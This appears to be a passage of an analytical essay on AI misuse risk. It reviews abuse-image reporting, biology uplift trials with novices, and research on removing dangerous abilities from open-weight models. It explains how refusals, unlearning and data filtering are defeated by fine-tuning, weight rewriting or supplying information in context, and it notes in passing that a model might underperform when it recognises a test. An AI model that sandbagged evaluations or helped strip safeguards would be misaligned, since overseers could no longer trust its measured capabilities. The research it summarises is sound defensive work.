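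The number of reports is a poor measure of the number of crimes for other reasons too. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 13.9 million were unique. Some people share an illegal image out of disgust or as a tasteless joke, and some reports concern teenagers who sent pictures to each other willingly. When Meta examined 150 accounts it had reported, it judged that more than three-quarters of the users had shown no malicious intent. Over a million of the reports in 2025 came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse imagery in data for training AI and gave no information about offenders or victims. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that such figures do not measure how common the crimes are.

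The fall in reports in 2024 is as misleading as the earlier rise. That year NCMEC began letting companies bundle reports about a single viral image, and Meta, the largest reporter, did so. Souras puts the number of separate incidents reported in 2024 at 29.2 million, which means bundling accounts for about 8.7 million of the 15.7 million drop. The other 7 million is a fall in reported incidents. Facebook alone reported about 6.9 million fewer, after Meta had begun encrypting Messenger conversations and could no longer read them. Souras concludes that the crimes continued undetected, which is more plausible than a sudden fall in offending on one service.

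### What image matching achieved

PhotoDNA turns a picture into a short code, or hash, that changes little when somebody resizes the picture or alters its colours. A company can compare the hash of each upload with a list of hashes from known abuse images, without an employee looking at every picture. NCMEC reviews an image at least three times before adding it to the list. By the end of 2025, it was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

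Matching made it possible to find millions of copies. It also spares analysts from viewing the same abuse repeatedly and lets them concentrate on new images, which may show a child who is still in danger. But it arrived eleven years after the CyberTipline opened, and it has not stopped old images from circulating. One child's images have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC. Nobody can say how much matching has reduced the total, because the amount of undetected material is unknown.

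Checking images against a list of known ones also cannot detect new images, including those just made with an AI image generator. Bursztein and colleagues found that 84 percent of the distinct images in their data appeared only once, while one appeared 491,200 times. The 84 percent figure is probably too high, because they used exact hashes, which treat a slightly altered copy as a new image.

Matching can also go wrong. Grimm describes how Discord, a chat service, closed the accounts of people whom pranksters had tricked into posting a harmless-looking picture. The picture came from the start of a video that showed illegal content later on, and Discord had put the harmless opening on its list too. Researchers have shown that people can alter images to escape PhotoDNA.

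### Why some harms took weeks and others years

Mirai and EternalBlue led to major attacks within a month of publication, whereas the first clear killings with partly 3D-printed guns came about six years after the first gun file. The attack programs' targets were already connected and unprotected, and one operator could reach hundreds of thousands of them without building anything. Someone with a gun file still has to make each weapon and take it to a victim.

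Motive probably mattered as well. Many of Mirai's targets were game servers, and far more people will knock a rival's game offline than will try to kill strangers. A few capable people could quickly do a great deal of harm with each new exploit, even without the novices whom Metasploit's critics feared.

Abuse imagery harmed its victims as soon as people shared it, but reports took decades to reach tens of millions a year. Making and sharing it never took much skill. The number of reports depended on how many people had cameras and internet connections, how many used large online services, and how thoroughly those services searched for the imagery.

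The defences differed in who had to act. Microsoft's patch worked only if the owners of millions of computers installed it, and Mirai's victims could not secure the cameras used to attack them, which belonged to other people. Image matching needed far fewer organisations to cooperate. In 2025 five companies sent more than three-quarters of all CyberTipline reports, and each could check uploads for all its users. But image matching requires the company to see what people send. For example, Facebook's reports fell after it encrypted Messenger.

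## What a model adds to web search: controlled trials in biology

Researchers can measure uplift more safely in biology than in bomb-making, where they cannot ask volunteers to build bombs. Students learn many of the skills needed to make a dangerous virus by working with harmless material, so trials can test those skills with harmless material too.

### Two null results from 2024

The first trials tested planning rather than laboratory work. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some using only the web and others also using a language model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that graders found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups' plans. With so few teams, RAND could have detected only a large effect. The models it tested dated from the summer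 of 2023 and sometimes refused to help.

OpenAI published a larger trial the same year. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, using either the web alone or the web and GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both trials tested models that are now more than three years old.

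### Ten novices at Los Alamos

Someone who can describe an experiment may still be unable to carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico who had never worked in a biology lab. Each tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five had the web and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five had only the web.

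Three of the five people with the model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the model's favour about one time in four. One more person in each group finished on the second attempt, which makes four with the model and two without, although the paper gives the total without the model as three. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap, and a lone attacker could not count on such help.

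In an early version of the study, volunteers used a model that worked with video and speech. Its instructions often mentioned a red button that the equipment did not have. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but some of its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy. If most people can finish a task with the web alone, a trial has little room to show uplift. A much larger trial later showed that a task hardly anyone can finish causes the same problem.

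### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the web, and 76 to use the web alone. From late June to late August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

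The first group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the companies' safety classifiers (separate filters for dangerous requests) switched off. The internet-only control group could search, watch videos and read forums, but could not post questions or send messages. The researchers also blocked the AI summaries that search engines now display, so the control represents the internet of a few years ago better than today's.

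The trial had five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together model the creation of a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small amounts of liquid and a final exercise in measuring RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Participants received a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They had to work out which methods and materials to use, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

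| Task | Web and models | Web alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

Hong and colleagues had chosen completion of all three core tasks as their main measure before the trial began. Four people with models managed it, and five without. (One online review says that nobody in either group did, which is wrong.)

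The result surprised many specialists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction). The respondents expected 12 percent of participants to finish the core tasks with the web alone and 27 percent with models. Both figures were too high, and the respondents were also wrong to expect that models would more than double the success rate.

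### What the trial could have missed

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had planned for 90 percent power, but they had assumed that about 19 percent of the web group and 40 percent of the model group would finish. So few participants finished that luck could easily hide a real difference, and two more finishers in the model group would have put it ahead.

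If models doubled the odds of finishing, we would expect nine or ten finishers in the model group, compared with five in the other. A trial of this size would detect such an effect only 36 percent of the time, and a tripling of the odds only 73 percent of the time. The main result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but weak evidence that models gave no help.

Hong and colleagues also combined the five tasks in one statistical model. It treats the tasks as related, so the many successes at growing cells help to estimate the effect on tasks where few people succeeded. For the core sequence, the estimated success rate with language models was 1.32 times the rate without them, with a 95 percent range from 0.69 to 2.35. For a new task of the same general type, the estimate was 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Language models probably helped a little, but they may not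 have helped at all, and they are unlikely to have tripled the success rate.

The 1.42 is less trustworthy than the main comparison, although people often quote it as the trial's result. Hong and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance. It also assumes that help with one laboratory task is evidence about help with another, but the observed ratios ranged from 0.85 to 1.58.

### Faster progress without more finishers

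The model group made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. A second analysis, based on how far each person got, estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability that models helped, depending on the task.

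The clearest gain was in growing cells. People with models succeeded about six days sooner on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5 percent of those without. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 40, but the researchers tested several tasks, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a gap by chance.

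Models seem to have helped most at the beginning. People who had them started more of the tasks and made their first request for DNA-assembly materials sooner. But they were no quicker to request the right materials, because the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, mistakes that a beginner is unlikely to notice.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. That makes sense, since skills like judging by eye whether cells are healthy are easier to show than to describe. By the end of the trial, participants with models had a lower opinion of them than in the second week, while those without models had become more convinced that models would have helped.

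People with more practice using the models might have done better. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model work out what went wrong. But people who used the models more or uploaded more images were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Success was more closely linked to scores on a reasoning test. A score one standard deviation higher went with almost double the odds, which is about as large as the difference between the groups with and without models.

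The trial was harder than real life in that participants couldn't study at home, ask a friend or carry on after August. It was easier in that Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, materials and DNA, which an attacker would have to obtain, in some cases from companies that screen orders. They also split the work into separate exercises and simplified some of them. A participant who completed all three core tasks had therefore not shown that they could set up a laboratory and make a virus from start to finish.

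### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to work on at computers. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, with models for some and only the web for others. The other 47 could program, and most spent up to 13 hours on one longer problem, with or without models. The models were the same generation as those in the Boston laboratory.

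Here the uplift was large, with average accuracy rising from about 5 percent with the web alone to over 17 percent with models. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, with a range from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 5 percent means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 4.16 to 19, or about 18 percent. Novices with models were therefore about three and a half times as accurate as those with the web alone, and this is the figure to compare with the 1.42 from the laboratory.

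On a test of solving practical problems in virology, novices scored 5.1 percent with the web and 27.7 percent with models. Specialists without models scored 22.2 percent. Novices with models beat the specialists on three of the four tests that both groups took. The specialists had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which makes this result less impressive.

Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a set of questions about laboratory research, the models scored 60.5 percent alone, while novices using them scored 42.2 percent. On a molecular biology test, the scores were 49.2 and 25.3 percent. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Participants outscored the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but a few had found some of those questions posted online.

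These results suggest that the trial mostly measured whether a model knew the answer and whether the novice accepted it. The one exception to the uplift fits this reading. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper for a long virology problem, and those with models scored slightly lower than those without, 53.4 percent against 58.2. The researchers suggest that a model would have helped participants find the paper, so handing it out removed that advantage. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so I wouldn't put much weight on this result alone.

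About 90 percent of the participants with models showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. That may be because a virology test question resembles student homework. Even so, the closed models of 2025 offered little more protection on such questions than an open-weight model would have.

### Why the two results are compatible

A novice at a computer can finish a task by copying a model's correct answer, but in a laboratory they must also carry the answer out, notice when something looks wrong, and describe the problem well enough for the model to diagnose it. Kenney's distinction between technical and practical knowledge applies here too. Models in 2025 were much better than the web at supplying technical knowledge and perhaps slightly better at building practical skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two trials, also concludes that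 uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

Web search was also more useful in the laboratory than for Zhang and colleagues' questions, where it helped little and left plenty of room for improvement. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 55 percent of the web group learned to grow cells without a model or a teacher, so even a perfect model could have raised that rate by a factor of at most about 1.8.

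The people who finished the core tasks also seem to have been unusually capable. In the web group, 18.4 percent succeeded at assembling DNA and 11.8 percent at producing the virus. If those successes had been unrelated, only about 2 percent would have managed both, yet 6.6 percent completed all three core tasks, so the same few people tended to succeed at each one. Only nine people finished in total, which is too few to tell whether models help such people more or less than they help the average beginner.

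Anterola and colleagues treat a biological attack as a chain of stages that must all succeed. The early stages depend mostly on finding information, while the later ones depend more on materials and hands-on skill. If a novice has a 20 percent chance of getting the knowledge right and then a 1 percent chance of doing the laboratory work, the overall chance of success is 0.2 percent. If a model raises the first figure to 80 percent, the overall chance rises to 0.8 percent. The difficulty of the laboratory work keeps the risk from any one person small, but the risk is still four times higher, which would matter if many people tried.

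The hands-on stages may become easier. Anterola and colleagues point to systems that guide laboratory work through smart glasses or hand parts of it to robots. Where these systems work, a task that used to require practice mainly requires information, and the large uplift in the computer trial becomes the better guide to what a model adds.

### Trained biologists and attack plans

Trained biologists already have much of the practical skill that novices lack. Anterola and colleagues summarise Anthropic's comparisons of experts' work with and without its models. Experts' written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) as without it. With Opus 4.5 (November 2025), they scored 1.97 times as high, just below a warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 (February 2026) slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and more prone to critical errors.

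The trials were small and the figures have no error ranges, so both the rise and the dip may be noise. Anterola and colleagues add that a model might perform worse if it recognises that it is being tested. A protocol that scores twice as many points also isn't necessarily twice as likely to work. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed.

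A larger trial from July 2026 again tested attack planning. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran with 527 non-experts. They planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper, using either a search engine or an unreleased model. Some wrote a plan with the model from the start, while others first wrote one without it and then revised it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

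Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only for radiological attacks, and the least uplift in biology. But their standard was demanding, because an improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. A model could give real help without meeting that standard. In chemistry, for example, it improved the practical side of revised plans but not the science.

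The experts estimated whether a plan would work, since nobody carried one out. Amazon was also testing its own product. It reports that after further training and an update to its content filter, the model no longer exceeded the limits for radiological attacks. The filter would be of little use in an open-weight release.

None of these trials tested how much a model helps trained biologists in a laboratory. Biologists might gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and spot bad advice. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the biologists' accuracy rose more than the students', although neither gain was statistically significant. METR (2026), which tests AI models and helped run the Boston trial, says such a study would be much harder to arrange, because experts are difficult to recruit and novel research has no agreed measure of success.

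### Closed models in the trials, open models in use

The main trials all used closed models, so their results apply to open-weight models only once those models are as capable. The best open-weight models have already passed the closed models of mid-2025 in general ability. They may lag further behind in biology, and tests without human participants are a better guide to that gap. Hong and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers that ordinary customers face, so their trial already resembles open use in that respect.

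The trial's estimate is not necessarily too low for better models. Hong and colleagues found that participants struggled partly because the models made mistakes, which newer models should make less often, and partly because practical skill takes time to learn, which a better model may not change much. They warn against treating their result as a worst case. People are also getting more used to working with models, and developers may build tools that make up for a beginner's poor questions.

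New models come out faster than trials can be run. According to METR, the Boston trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which four new leading models came out. METR proposes running a new trial about every six months. If one showed a large uplift, companies could tighten the safeguards on models already in use, and the few months of extra risk before then might be tolerable.

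METR notes that this plan works only where a company can reverse its decision, and an open-weight release can't be reversed. Developers of open-weight models therefore need the evidence before release, when they are least likely to have it. They could test a closed model of similar ability, or treat an earlier trial of such a model as a warning about their own model.

### What an uplift of 1.42 would mean

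The trials measure only one factor in expected harm, the chance of success, and only for parts of an attack. To show how much this leaves out, the table applies the laboratory estimate to a hypothetical case in which 1,000 people attempt something harmful each year and 1 percent succeed using the web alone.

| Case | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Web alone | 1,000 | 10 |
| With models, low end of range (0.74) | 1,000 | 7 |
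| With models, best estimate (1.42) | 1,000 | 14 |
| With models, high end of range (2.62) | 1,000 | 26 |
| Web alone, twice as many attempts | 2,000 | 20 |
| With models, twice as many attempts | 2,000 | 28 |

On the best estimate, models add about four successes per 1,000 attempts. Doubling the attempts to 2,000 would add ten successes, even if nobody became better at the task. The newcomers would probably be less capable than the people who would have tried anyway. But even if they were half as likely to succeed, there would be about 21 successes in total with models, and the extra attempts would account for more of the increase than the uplift would.

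The answer changes if knowledge is the only obstacle. Applying the odds ratio from Zhang and colleagues' computer trial would turn 10 successes into about 40, more than doubling the number of attempts would. The laboratory figure is a better guide to the risk of someone making a virus, and the computer figure to harms that someone can carry out entirely on a computer, although neither trial tested an actual attack.

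Trials of this kind cannot show whether models lead more people to attempt a crime, because the researchers fix the number of attempts when they recruit and pay their volunteers. The closest evidence is that Hong and colleagues' participants started more of the tasks when they had models. But they were all paid and knew the work was legal, so this is weak evidence of how models affect someone deciding whether to attempt a crime.

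## Why dangerous abilities are hard to remove from released weights

Developers who plan to publish a model's weights can train it to refuse dangerous requests, make it forget a dangerous subject, or avoid teaching it that subject at all. A closed provider can supplement any of these measures with filters and account checks. Once the weights are public, the measure has to work without these protections, even against people who can change any of the weights.

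### Making a model decline

Refusals are the easiest safeguard to defeat, because anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove them and leave the underlying knowledge intact. Casper and colleagues report that people have already published thousands of models altered this way.

Some researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) trained six copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to refuse questions on invented facts about film directors. They hardened three of the copies against one known method of removing refusals. After an attack of that type, the hardened copies still refused at least 89 percent of the questions, while the ordinary copies refused none. But fine-tuning overcame the refusals in all six copies, even at the smallest amount the researchers measured.

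### How unlearning works

Unlearning aims to take away the ability itself, so that someone who strips out the refusals finds little underneath. It usually begins after a test has shown that a finished model can do something dangerous. The developer collects a forget set, which contains examples of the unwanted material, and a retain set, which contains examples of what the model should still be able to do. Further training then adjusts the weights to make the model worse on the forget set while keeping it steady on the retain set. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, describe a pattern that most methods share. In simplified form, the training tries to minimise this sum:

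ability left on the forget set + λ × damage on the retain set

A larger λ protects useful abilities better but weakens the forgetting. Methods differ mainly in how they handle the forget set. Some lower the probability that the model produces the right answer, and others scramble the internal signals that the unwanted material triggers.

The developer then has to check whether the removal worked. Proud and Fram set two conditions:

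fall in other abilities ≤ ε

highest score on the target ability, across every allowed attack and question format ≤ τ

The developer chooses the limits ε and τ in advance. For example, when Proud and Fram tried to remove a model's skill at programming in Perl, they required that its success rates in Python and Bash each fall by less than ten percentage points.

The second condition is demanding because it applies to the "highest" score. Suppose the limit is 30 percent, and an edited model scores 5 percent on open questions, 8 percent on multiple-choice questions and 70 percent on yes-or-no questions. The model fails because an attacker will ask yes-or-no questions. The condition also has to define what is "allowed", because anyone with enough computing power can train a new model from scratch. The test therefore has to cap the attacker's budget, and if a model passes, recovering the ability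 is expensive but still possible.

Li and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the altered model can still do ordinary work. This excludes attacks that wreck the model and, in effect, build a new one. But someone who wants a single dangerous ability may not care whether the model can do anything else, so Proud and Fram's definition of success is safer for this purpose.

### Facts that survive a refusal

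Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, tested several unlearning methods on public models with up to 8 billion parameters, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. In one experiment, they trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions and to give a plausible wrong place name if someone removed the refusals. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?"

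The researchers then had a much weaker model suggest answers, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa, and asked the edited models about each one in turn, without altering the weights further. When the suggestions included the right answer, the edited models picked it 90.8 percent of the time, compared with 96.2 percent for the original model.

The edited models still had the knowledge, but it would hardly have helped an attacker in this case. Across all 159 questions, they picked the right answer 83.7 percent of the time, while the weak model's majority answer was right 85.2 percent of the time. Recognising right answers would be more useful in difficult science, where a weak model would do worse, for instance to a beginner choosing between web pages that contradict each other. Proud and Fram had also looked at some of the questions while designing the experiment.

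The researchers had no more success with a well-known method that scrambles internal signals. In the eight runs with the deepest edits, the models scored only 47 to 60 percent when choosing between possible endings to a sentence, but they answered yes-or-no questions about the same facts correctly every time. All 24 versions the researchers tried also damaged other abilities more than the limits allowed.

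### A programming skill that came back

Proud and Fram judged the removal of Perl by running the programs that the model wrote, since a model can go on producing text that looks like Perl long after its programs have stopped working. Qwen3-8B passes text through a stack of 36 layers. When the researchers edited all of them at once, the model's Perl declined slowly and then collapsed. In one run, the share of problems it solved fell from 94 to 46 percent over 367 training steps, and then to 11 percent in the next six. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a small batch of examples.)

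A collapse that sudden is hard to stop at the right moment. The researchers tried to do so in five new runs, but three damaged the model's Bash ability before removing enough of its Perl ability. They then added Bash to the retain set and did five more runs, all of which damaged Bash first.

Editing a single layer worked better. All five runs removed about half or more of the model's Perl performance and stayed within the damage limits. Training on eight examples then restored at least half of what each model had lost, so a model that had fallen from 94 to 40 percent would be back to 67 percent or more.

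Rounding can also weaken gentle edits. Developers often train with 32-bit numbers but publish weights as 16-bit numbers, and the conversion erases any change smaller than roughly 0.2 to 0.4 percent of a weight's value. In early runs with two gentle methods, correct Perl answers became less probable during training, but the drop was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies. A developer who tested only the training version would have overestimated how much of the ability had been removed. Rounding is no defence against attackers, because it can erase their gentlest changes but not stronger ones.

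Proud and Fram tried four ways of finding where a model stores a piece of knowledge and deleting only that part, and none clearly beat untargeted editing. One method lowered accuracy on film facts from 90 percent to between 66 and 70 percent before it began to reduce accuracy on neighbouring facts.

These were small models, and many of the experiments were exploratory. Larger models might keep their skills more separate, and researchers may find a better removal method. But if eight examples can bring back a skill, an attacker doesn't need to be clever or wealthy to do it.

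### Why edited models relearn quickly

Li and colleagues explain that unlearning controls what a model produces now, but not how fast it changes when somebody trains it further. They demonstrated this with a model that had never seen the facts used in the experiment, which were about 20 invented authors. They first applied four unlearning methods using some of the facts, then trained the model on other facts about the same authors. The score for how much of each answer the model could reproduce rose from 0.03 to 0.26 with one method and from 0.11 to 0.33 with another.

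A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* noted that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025). Casper and colleagues found that inventors of new defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted several hundred steps. Inventors have less reason than outsiders to look hard for attacks that break their own methods, which is a reason for caution about their results and about those for data filtering.

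### Never teaching the subject

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that they don't have to remove the resulting abilities from the weights later. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a paper from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this approach on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The researchers first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. A simple program then searched all the training data for those terms. About 92 percent of documents passed without further review. A document with at least two of the terms could go to a second filter, a small model that judged whether the text was really about the risky subject or only shared some of its vocabulary, as a page on food hygiene might. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing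 power as the training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The strictest version skipped the second filter and dropped every document the word search flagged, which was 8.4 percent of documents in the main training data and 9.4 percent in a smaller, more specialised collection for the final phase. A milder version used the second filter in the final phase and dropped only 5 percent of that collection.

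O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with a standard set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts related to biological threats. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original test, while random guessing would score 25 percent. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance.

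The researchers found no loss of common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology. They warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss. Their models were also weaker than other open models of similar size, so the tests cannot rule out losses that would appear only in a stronger model.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about risky biology, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could resist. Harmless training did not weaken the filter's effect either. But the strongest alternative method, which scrambles internal signals, soon stopped working when the researchers trained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. A company that adapts a model protected this way could remove the protection by accident.

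### What 10,000 steps are worth

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, because someone who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands. Their own attack took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip per hour. They expect the real obstacle to be good training material, since the documents and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create. Casper and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, say it is unclear how much of an obstacle the need for such material is.

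How hard a dangerous ability is to remove probably depends on the subject. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences instead of text. Its developers left viruses known to infect humans out of the training data. Another team could still get that data and later trained the model on some of those viruses. It gained a modest ability to identify variants of the Covid-19 virus that evade immunity.

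An attacker can also give the model the missing information when using it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary with each question. Adding the signal-scrambling method made the models worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and supplied the summaries.

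O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves. That is true when the question has a one-line answer, but a beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which paper to look for or how to apply it. A model with background knowledge might do much better in that situation than one without. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search the web better than non-experts, but they know of no test of whether the same holds for large models on realistic tasks.

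Filtering training data prevents some abilities better than others. In earlier studies, models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not on general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Even for facts, filtering does not always work. Casper and colleagues report that it was not durable for some narrower scientific topics, and that one form of it was ineffective for gpt-oss in OpenAI's worst-case tests.

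O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about the risky subject. They had a language model rewrite the documents with errors and mixed these versions into the final phase of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the biology-like text helped the models guess the answers.

### The dispute over *Deep Ignorance*

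In a University of Oxford statement, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper itself, however, reports resistance only to the attacks the researchers tried. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that even this resistance may come from the form in which the researchers published the weights.

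Two models can give identical answers to every question and still learn at very different speeds. Rosati and colleagues give the example of a tiny model that multiplies its input by two weights, *a* and *b*. The output is always 0 if *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, and also if both weights are 0. An attacker wants to teach the model to copy its input, and neither version contains any information about that task.

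Training changes each weight according to how much a small change in it would improve the output. When *b* is 1, raising *a* has an immediate effect, and the model can learn the task in a single step. When both weights are 0, ordinary training never starts, because changing either one alone does nothing while the other still multiplies everything by 0. So a model that contains no information about a task may still learn it quickly.

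Rosati and colleagues then tested the strictly filtered and unfiltered models from O'Brien and colleagues. They made a copy of each model with its weights rewritten in an equivalent form, which left its answers unchanged, and trained all four versions on questions about risky biology. The table gives average scores after training.

| Model | Form of the weights | Score on training questions | Score on 100 new questions | Typical steps to reach 60% in training |
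|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | As published | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | As published | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | Rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | Rewritten | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

As published, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one, as O'Brien and colleagues had found. Rewriting the filtered model's weights eliminated this disadvantage on the training questions and more than halved it on the new ones. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights made it learn more slowly than the published filtered model, even though its training had included all the risky material. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance once the form of the weights is taken into account.

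The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Rosati and colleagues ran each version of their attack three times, using 1,172 examples and only 293 steps per run. O'Brien and colleagues' attacks ran for more than 30 times as many steps. Rosati and colleagues also trained the models on multiple-choice questions instead of scientific text. They used the full question set, on which always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, and the two lowest scores on new questions are no better than that. The models may have partly learned how to take the test, which a biology filter was not meant to prevent.

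Rosati and colleagues claim their experimental result only for these runs and this budget, and accept that filtering and unlearning can still be useful. But they have found a gap in the earlier tests. Rewriting the weights requires almost no resources, so a fair test has to allow it. Until somebody repeats the long attack on rewritten weights, the figure of 10,000 steps applies only to the weights as O'Brien and colleagues published them.

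Unlearning has the same problem. Rosati and colleagues suppressed a very small language model's ability to recognise two categories of news story. Restoring it took 280 steps, but only 25 after they rewrote the weights. They made this comparison just once.

### Tamper-resistant training and removable modules

Tamper-resistant training tries to control how a model responds to later training, as well as what it produces at release. Many methods simulate attacks during training and adjust the model to withstand them. Li and colleagues train a disposable copy of the model on some of the forbidden material and note which internal parts change most. They then train the real model so that those parts hardly react to it. The tiny model with two zeros is an extreme case of their goal.

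In a preliminary experiment, researchers completely blocked learning in the 10% of the model's parts that had changed most, but the model still learned about three-quarters as much as it would have otherwise. The finished method resisted attacks better than older unlearning methods did, though this result again comes from the inventors' own tests. Someone who has the weights can also use methods other than ordinary training.

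Another approach is to control, during training, which part of the model stores knowledge of a subject. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to make chosen documents change only chosen parts of a model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to build separate modules for subjects such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. A developer can remove most of what the model learned about a subject by detaching its module.

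In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, those without a module behaved much like those trained on filtered data. As the models grew, filtering removed more of the unwanted ability, while the loss of other abilities stayed small. This gives some reason to expect that the results will carry over to larger models, although the largest open-weight models have hundreds of times as many parameters. Training one modular model to serve five groups of users with different permissions cost a fifth as much as training five filtered models.

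A company could publish the main model but keep the virology module off the open internet, where anyone could download it, and offer it only to vetted laboratories through a supervised service. The published model is likely to share the weaknesses of a filtered one, including the ability to use information that someone supplies later.

### Why useful and dangerous knowledge overlap

Perl and Bash are separate languages, but Proud and Fram could rarely remove a model's knowledge of one without harming its knowledge of the other. Dangerous and useful knowledge often overlap much more than these languages do, as in the search for software flaws. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an unsolved problem. Companies also have little reason to try, since strong coding ability is highly valuable for legitimate work, as Bengio and colleagues note.

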